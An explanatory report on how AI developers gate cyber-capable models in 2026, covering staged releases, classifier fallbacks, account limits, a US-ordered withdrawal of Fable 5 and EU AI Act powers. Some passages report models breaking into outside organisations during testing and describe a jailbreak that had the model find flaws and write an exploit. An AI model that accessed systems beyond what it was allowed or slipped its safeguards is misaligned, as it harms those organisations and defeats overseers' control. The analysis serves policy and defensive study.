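In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", found the low number of repairs odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. The company has a good reason not to publish unrepaired flaws, but outsiders have to trust its totals in the meantime. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first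 model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, which is some evidence against his claim.

Slow repairs limit how much defenders gain from a delay. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to repair on average. At that rate, a small project that repairs one flaw at a time would need 20 weeks to fix ten. It could repair about four in the roughly two months between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, but not quite one in the 13 days between Argon's two releases. Large companies with their own security teams can work on many flaws at once, so they gain much more from the same delay.

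Users also have to install the repairs. A published repair can show attackers where the flaw was, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. If attackers get such a model while many computers still lack the update, the published repairs could help them choose targets.

Defenders keep some advantage even after the general release, because the public version of Fable has safeguards that verified defenders can avoid. That advantage lasts only until attackers can get a similar model without safeguards. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By the end of September, OpenAI and Google had both restricted models because of the models' hacking capabilities, though neither had released one to the public without safeguards.

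Nobody knows how many attacks the staged release prevented, because nobody could observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser offers a limited comparison. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. This suggests that early access helped Mozilla fix flaws sooner, although it may also have searched harder the second time. The comparison does not show how many of the 271 flaws attackers would have found and used.

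Researchers could later compare attacks on Glasswing partners' software with attacks on similar software from companies outside the programme. This comparison would be difficult because Anthropic chose partners whose software was unusually important, which may also make it a more attractive target.

### Do tiers serve the companies that run them?

Tiered access also has commercial advantages. Google sends Fairwind applicants to its cloud sales teams, Anthropic requires a paid account, and OpenAI's life science programme considers only institutions that already have an agreement with it. Withholding a model because it is too powerful is also good publicity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public at twice the price of its Opus models.

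Some limits on access are due to a shortage of computing capacity, not safety concerns, though the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. i-SCOOP reported that Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and charge separately for it until the company had enough capacity.

These advantages do not show that the safety reasons are false. Anthropic gave up two months of sales by keeping Mythos Preview from the public, and Astra's results suggest that the danger is real. Anthropic has also offered $35 million in free credits for defensive work, and OpenAI has offered $10 million, though recipients can spend the credits only on the models of the company that issued them.

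The harder objection, raised by Security Point Break, is that tiers make private laboratories the gatekeepers of powerful defensive tools. It quoted Justin Beals, head of the compliance company Strike Graph, who supports controlled releases but says that "opacity is not a security strategy". Anthropic has since published detailed entry requirements for its cyber tiers, so applicants can now see what evidence they need. But Anthropic makes the decisions itself, except in the highest tier, where the US government takes part.

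## How is a model's capability reduced for risky requests?

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as risky, Anthropic has a weaker model answer it instead. OpenAI has used the same method and also limits whole accounts after repeated flags. Harmful requests are so rare that most flagged requests are probably harmless, so it matters a lot how these limits affect people flagged by mistake.

### One request to Fable 5

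Suppose a network administrator asks Fable 5 to list the services that outsiders can see on the company's web server. The administrator wants to close the unnecessary ones, but an attacker might want the same list before a break-in. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the request goes through these steps:

1. Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads, such as files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's own words would not.
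2. If the classifiers don't flag anything, Fable starts to answer. They can still stop the answer partway through.
3. If they flag the request, Anthropic's software sends it to a weaker model instead. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, and biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5.
4. The administrator sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
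5. The conversation stays with Opus until the administrator switches back to Fable. Switching back may cause another fallback, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or send it to a weaker model. If outside software uses Fable through Anthropic's API, a flagged request ends without an answer unless the software's developers have set up a fallback.

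### The safety margin

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. "Dual use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

| Category | Examples | Intended result with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power supply | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
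| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The administrator's request is low-risk dual use. Anthropic blocks many such requests as a safety margin, deliberately setting its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably benign. A wider margin lowers the threshold for flagging, so the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests that look fairly innocent. Anthropic said in June that it had made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fewer benign requests to fall back over time.

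Some of Fable's false positives therefore result from policy rather than malfunction, which complicates Anthropic's statistics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". A harmless request that Anthropic blocks on purpose may not count under that definition, although the administrator still gets the weaker model.

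Anthropic set an especially wide margin for biology, blocking almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that harmless research can look dangerous. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

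Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier in August. Its staff rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted topics, consulted experts, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Fable can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

A more capable model can need a wider margin. Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than Fable 5, so Anthropic widened the cyber margin again. Even so, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. Better classifiers could explain the drop, and Anthropic also stopped restricting one common task, looking for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

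### Why are most flagged requests harmless?

Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It stops 99 harmful requests, but it also flags 1 percent of the 999,900 harmless ones, or 9,999. The chance that a flagged request is harmful is:

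99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

This is called the base-rate problem, because the share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful requests are. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same classifier would catch 9,900 of them and wrongly flag 9,900 harmless ones, so half of its flags would be correct.

The developer can move the threshold or add a second check. The table shows how each might affect the original million requests, using invented but plausible error rates.

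| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Lower threshold: catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 100 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Higher threshold: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Original threshold plus a second check | 94 | 1,000 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold stops one more harmful request but also causes 39,996 more false positives. That could be worthwhile if the request might help someone make a biological weapon, but it is hardly worthwhile if the request would produce one more spam email.

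The second check runs only on the 10,098 requests that the classifier has flagged, so the developer can use a slower and more accurate system. In the table, it confirms 95 percent of the harmful requests and clears 90 percent of the harmless ones. Together, the two checks leave as many false positives as the higher threshold does but stop four more harmful requests. The second check also releases five harmful requests that the classifier had caught, because the developer now blocks a request only if it fails both checks.

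*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, describes an additional check in which Claude assesses the safety of a conversation after each of its responses. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

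If the 94 and 1 percent rates applied to the 10,098 flagged requests in the example, about 93 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones would stay flagged, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But this assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and they probably don't. Both can wrongly flag a harmless request that looks like preparation for an attack. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the false positives, about 5,000 harmless requests would stay flagged.

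The published rates also measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harmful conversations that both systems missed. Self-assessment happens after the model responds, so it cannot prevent the response and is more useful for choosing which conversations people should review. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not found.

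### What does a wrongly flagged user lose?

Anthropic described a fallback at launch as "a far better experience than an outright refusal", which is probably right for most harmless requests. Suppose an answer from Fable is worth 1 to the user, an answer from Opus 0.8 and a refusal 0. Refusing the 9,999 harmless requests in the example reduces the total value to users by 9,999, while sending them to Opus reduces it by about 2,000.

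Fallback also allows a wider safety margin. If Opus answered the 49,995 false positives at the lower threshold, the total loss to users would be 9,999, the same as from refusals at the original threshold. Under these assumptions, a developer that uses fallback instead of refusing can flag five times as many harmless requests for the same total loss.

The value of 0.8 is a guess, but benchmark results suggest it is reasonable on average. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 demanding technical tasks in subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs. In the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's scores of 52.3 percent for Opus 5 and 60.9 percent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 therefore scored about 86 percent as high as Mythos 5.1. Cybersecurity requests go to the older Opus 4.8, though, so users who make them may lose more capability.

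An average also hides the people who need the stronger model most. If only Fable can complete a task, falling back to Opus is no better than a refusal. It can be worse if the user spends an hour finding out that the answer doesn't work. A fallback also doesn't help much in these situations:

- Opus has safeguards of its own and may block the request too.
- The flag comes early in a long task, and the user does not notice that Opus is doing all the remaining work.
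- The request comes from outside software whose developers have not set up a fallback.

A blocked request can also cost the user slightly more money. If the biology classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, and charges separately for the answer from Opus. The company says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does not charge for such blocks in cybersecurity, where it says false positives are more common than in biology.

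Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent on Terminal-Bench, 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. None of the tasks was about cybersecurity, but Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards. paddo interprets the gap as the performance users lose to safeguards in work that has nothing to do with hacking.

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 5.1 points or more about one time in 14. The gap may also overstate what users of the released model lose, because Anthropic said it reflected "earlier, less precise" safeguards.

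Fallback can also be less safe than refusal, because the weaker model may answer a request that the stronger one would have refused. Anthropic found that this made Fable 5.1 with fallbacks slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone. In one of its tests of attacks on coding agents, the safeguards sent 64 percent of requests to a weaker model. Every successful attack came from a weaker model's response, and none came from the 2,826 responses by Fable 5.1 itself.

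The comparison is somewhat biased against the weaker models because the classifiers sent them the requests that looked most dangerous. In ordinary use, too, the riskiest-looking requests go to a model with weaker defences, so a fallback protects people only if that model lacks the dangerous ability or refuses to use it.

### How often does Fable fall back?

At Fable 5's launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Outside testers found higher rates on their own questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, recorded fallbacks on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

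These results are compatible because most people rarely ask about either subject, so a safeguard that blocks nearly everything in both can still affect fewer than one session in 20. That average rate is almost meaningless for biologists and security analysts, who ask about these subjects more often.

The choice of sessions as the unit also matters. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary from June, points out that a session can be one short question or an agent's work over several hours. If each check has a probability q of triggering a fallback and a session involves n independent checks, the chance of at least one fallback is:

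1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1 percent, a session with five checks has a 0.5 percent chance of a fallback, while an agent's session with 300 checks has a 26 percent chance. These figures assume that checks are independent, but in practice a project that triggers one flag is more likely to trigger another. Even so, the average across all sessions is a poor guide to the fallback rate for long tasks, which Fable is best at.

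The main figures Anthropic has published since the launch are reductions:

| Date | Model | Change reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Biology safeguards trigger 85% less often on benign questions |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives from cyber safeguards |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |

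The two biology figures probably describe a single improvement, since Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. The cyber figures are hard to interpret without knowing the starting point. When Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July, it added a stricter classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often. If the company measured the 60 percent reduction from that level, part of the reduction only reversed the July increase.

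The new overall rate also cannot be calculated from these percentages without knowing biology's share of fallbacks. Suppose fallbacks had occurred in exactly 5 percent of sessions at launch. An 85 percent cut in biology fallbacks would have lowered that rate to about 2.9 percent if biology had accounted for half of them, but only to about 4.6 percent if it had accounted for a tenth. A drop in fallbacks also does not show how many harmful requests now get through. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

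Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again with strong cyber and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The 0.7-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on the scientific test mentioned earlier is the best available indication of how much these safeguards reduce performance, but it is not a fallback rate and does not cover security work.

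### Limits on whole accounts at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced classifiers for suspicious cyber activity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, and warned that they might affect legitimate developers. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a developer's guide from April, describes how they worked. The model refused clearly malicious requests. When the classifiers flagged a request as suspicious, OpenAI rerouted it to the less capable GPT-5.2 and told the user. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from the account until it lifted the restriction or the user qualified for its trusted access programme.

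This is a graduated response aimed at users, while Anthropic's fallback applies to a request and the conversation around it. OpenAI has since used several measures of this kind, but they belong to different models and services, so they do not form a single series of escalating steps.

| What triggers the measure | What OpenAI does | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicious cyber request to GPT-5.3-Codex | Reroutes it to GPT-5.2 | That request |
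| Repeated flags on GPT-5.3-Codex | Reroutes to GPT-5.2 | Every request from the account |
| Many risky cyber or biology requests to GPT-5.6 | Runs extra safety checks, which can slow responses | Potentially every request from the account |
| Suspicious cyber activity above set thresholds in outside software | Temporarily withdraws access to the model | One user or a whole organisation |
| A high-risk assessment of a user of Astra | Makes the model refuse more | Cyber requests from that user |

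An account's history gives OpenAI more information than a single request. In the base-rate example, only one flagged request in a hundred was harmful. Someone who repeatedly triggers flags is more likely to be an attacker than someone who triggers only one, which is Stigler's point about repeat offenders.

But harmless users can also be flagged repeatedly because of their work. Suppose OpenAI restricted any account with ten or more flags in a week, and two harmless developers each sent 300 requests that week. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the first developer's requests, that developer has about a 0.1 percent chance of reaching ten flags. If the second developer writes login software and the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of those requests, the chance is about 93 percent.

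User reports suggest that such errors were a problem in the spring. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* lists login systems, network software and security tests among the work that triggered false positives. One developer reported being flagged while reorganising their own program's user interface. These reports show what kinds of mistakes the classifier made but not how common they were, because people whose requests went through normally had nothing to report.

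With GPT-5.6, released in the summer, OpenAI emphasized checking more than rerouting. If an account sends many potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on everything the account sends to the stronger versions of the model, including requests unrelated to security or biology. If a response passes, the user gets the stronger model's answer after a delay. Users who don't want to wait can retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and weaker version.

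The checks stop when recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and the temporary period has ended, though new risky activity can extend it. OpenAI states that a notice does not by itself mean the user has broken its rules. Because the checks are temporary, users can return to less restricted access more easily than under permanent bans. People whose ordinary work keeps triggering flags benefit less, because each new flag can prolong the restriction. They can contact OpenAI support or apply for trusted access.

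The limits are stricter for outside software that sends requests to OpenAI's specialised cyber models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily suspend access if suspicious activity exceeds its thresholds. If the software attaches a separate identifier to each user, OpenAI can restrict only the user involved, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one customer's activity could cause all of a security company's other customers to lose access. Organisations can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day suspension ends.

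*Safety overview* (2026) explains that OpenAI returned to refusal for some of its least trusted users, training Astra to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. OpenAI also monitors these users with more context than a single conversation. It made Astra harder to manipulate in general, although users can sometimes bypass any of these safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

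Refusal avoids passing the riskiest requests to a model with weaker defences, but a harmless user whom OpenAI has wrongly assessed as high risk gets no answer. The base-rate problem applies to users as well as requests. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and OpenAI correctly assesses 99 percent of both malicious and harmless users, about 99 percent of the users it treats as high risk will be harmless.

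## What happened when a government had a model withdrawn?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, and the company responded by withdrawing both for all users. The government acted after learning that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on one of them, Fable 5. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that no government had previously caused a developer to suspend a model for the general public, although Italy had forced ChatGPT offline within its borders in 2023.

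### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to its Project Glasswing partners. It received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models the same day and kept its other models running.

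Export controls restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, and US rules can treat access by a foreign employee in an American office as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a stricter classifier. Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, still waited for Mythos 5 while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

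Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports the terms from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The government could therefore still threaten removal, and Ayres and Braithwaite consider such a threat necessary for milder measures to work.

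### Why did a limit on foreigners shut out everyone?

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company could comply only by blocking everyone.

A rough check, such as blocking foreign internet addresses, would not have solved the problem, because it would have admitted a French student in Boston and excluded an American in Paris. Even an accurate check makes mistakes at this scale. Suppose a service has a million users, 600,000 of them foreign, and a check classifies 99 percent of each group correctly. It would admit 6,000 foreigners and exclude 4,000 Americans, and each foreigner admitted could put the company in breach of the order.

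Business customers made this even harder, because Anthropic knows which company pays for access but often doesn't know which of that company's employees or customers is using the model. Greenberg Traurig warned that the restriction could apply to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other software that sends requests to Fable 5. Mythos 5 probably presented the same difficulty, because Anthropic had vetted the organisations in Project Glasswing, but an American company among them could still employ foreign engineers.

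The dispute was ended by a classifier that blocks a type of request whoever sends it, so no identity check was needed. The government could have asked for this first, perhaps with a wider safety margin while Anthropic trained the new classifier. That would have addressed a worry about one technique, but it would have been less satisfactory if officials feared that foreign governments would soon find others.

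### Was the bypass dangerous?

The government has published little about its reasons. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. By Anthropic's later account, the directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its main backers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix whatever was wrong with it.

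The administration also worried that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models, Sobhan reports, and the CIA director compared the most capable ones to nuclear weapons.

Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual. In the company's tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

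These are Anthropic's own tests, and it had an obvious interest in the result, but it also received outside support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the government's action. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

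Reproducing the examples shows that those outputs added little danger, but not how dangerous the technique's worst output could have been. An official who learned that someone had bypassed the safeguards on an exceptionally capable hacking model could not immediately know whether the same prompt would also reveal serious, unknown flaws. Because an exploit cannot be recalled once an attacker has it, that uncertainty gives some support to a short suspension while experts test the technique, but less to one lasting 19 days.

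The two sides also disagreed about how safe a public model has to be. Anthropic had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. It aimed to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to catch the rest by monitoring. It stored customers' data for 30 days for this purpose. The US government had helped test the safeguards before release. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

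Critics faulted both the government and Anthropic. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight." David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming Washington in April by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon, though Sacks conceded there was "some truth to it".

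AsiaOne also noted that Fable 5 stayed offline after the government had cleared the more powerful Mythos 5. The two decisions are less inconsistent than they look because Mythos 5 returned only to a small group of approved defenders, while Fable 5, the public version, depended on the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed.

### What did the shutdown and the repair cost?

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It had been public for only three days, so people had little time to come to depend on it. But some business software switches automatically to the newest model, so companies could lose a service they had never chosen. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every tool that might call Fable 5 and to check their contracts and data rules before moving work to another model. The German broadcaster DW called the order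 a potentially major setback for Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public.

The withdrawal also had diplomatic effects. The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European technology commissioner, called Europe a trusted partner, while the Commission warned that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the EU to rely less on foreign AI.

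Users regained access to Fable 5, but its new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information too vague to help an attacker. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about restricted coding and about blocked answers to basic biology questions. The biology complaints may have had little to do with the new classifier, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology requests since launch.

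The 99 percent figure applies to one technique, not to jailbreaks that work differently, and Anthropic has not published how many more harmless requests the new classifier flagged. The safety benefit is also doubtful on Anthropic's own account, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which the company had just shown could find the same flaws. If its tests were right, the repair inconvenienced programmers to stop Fable 5 from doing something Opus 4.8 could do anyway. The repair may still have been worthwhile if the technique could also have produced more dangerous results, or simply because it got the model back online.

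### OpenAI's approved customers

The government handled OpenAI's next model differently. On 26 June, the day the government partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government requested this. The company submitted names and officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI released Sol to everyone on 9 July, after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026).

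| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Form of intervention | Binding order | Request that OpenAI accepted |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before public release |
| Rule | Exclude all foreign nationals | Admit only approved customers |
| Who had access | Nobody | About 20 customers at first |
| Wait for public access | 19 days | 13 days |

Both interventions responded to the same worry about hacking, but the rule for Sol was much easier to apply. OpenAI had to identify about 20 approved customers, while Anthropic would have had to establish the nationality of every user. A list of approved customers is also safer when information is missing, because a developer can leave out an applicant it knows nothing about.

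The wait for Sol was less disruptive because no one outside the preview had begun using it. OpenAI planned to use the time to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks, on top of 700,000 hours of automated testing on graphics processors. It also wanted to find out whether the safeguards let legitimate customers finish their normal work. Twenty trusted customers could help answer that, but would reveal little about how criminals might behave.

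It is debatable how voluntary the arrangement was. OpenAI presented it as cooperation, whereas *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the preview "government-mandated". The order against Anthropic had come two weeks earlier, so any developer would have known what the government could do to a company that refused. OpenAI assessed Sol as below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

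Neither company had finished rules to consult. On 2 June, President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to powerful models for up to 30 days, but the framework did not yet exist. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics feared officials could favour some companies, because there were no published criteria and no right of appeal. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and everyone else.

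### The steps in EU law

The EU has written down more of its procedure. Its AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and sets extra rules for the most advanced ones because they may pose "systemic" risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the main powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

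| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Mitigation (Article 93) | Ask the developer to reduce a risk | The evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern |
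| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Ask the developer to limit the model's availability or take it off the market | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million. The measures under Article 93 are formally requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. The Commission can also accept a developer's commitments to reduce a risk and make them binding. Lutnick did roughly the same in his letter, without a comparable statute for AI.

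In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers what customers already have. A recall is realistic for a model on the developer's own servers but not for an open-weight model. Restricting a model in the EU market should be easier than excluding users of a particular nationality, since a developer can use billing addresses and approximate locations to identify users in the EU, though imperfectly.

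The Commission does not have to take the steps in order. Article 93 requires an evaluation before mitigation measures but does not state the same condition for withdrawal. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, also allow urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before formal proceedings begin. These measures require an apparent infringement of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

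A sudden withdrawal like the one in June is thus possible in Europe too, but the Commission would have to identify a rule that the developer seemed to have broken. A narrow jailbreak might not be enough, because the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, not to prevent every jailbreak. Developers have stronger protection against fines. The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, which is longer than Fable 5 was unavailable. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

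These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, still prefers to start with technical discussions and may use the formal powers if discussions are not enough. That month, it made its first regulatory move by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

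The first serious test involves two similar cases. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained access to three other organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

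Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission has not publicly gone beyond requests for information in either case. Some lawyers doubt that it can, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could withdraw a model from customers but might have no power over the same model during its developer's tests.

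### A scale for safeguard failures

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since proposed one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

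An assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** for how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker learn the technique?

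If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it, for example, if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

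By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right. With the scale, both sides would have known in June which evidence mattered. They could still have disagreed, since officials could have disputed the tests or asked what else the technique could do. Officials could have asked an independent laboratory to run the Amazon prompts on several public models, which could take less than two weeks.

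When risk is measured against existing tools, however, the same jailbreak gets a lower score as public models get better at hacking, even though attackers have more dangerous tools than before. A developer could then correctly report that a jailbreak added nothing new while the industry as a whole was making attacks easier. The scale measures how much risk one failure adds, so a government would need another measure for the total risk.

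The draft also says little about how to respond at each level. In June, Anthropic promised an immediate response only for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer and a government could agree that a jailbreak was CJS-2 and still disagree about whether to respond with a new classifier, a list of approved customers or withdrawal.

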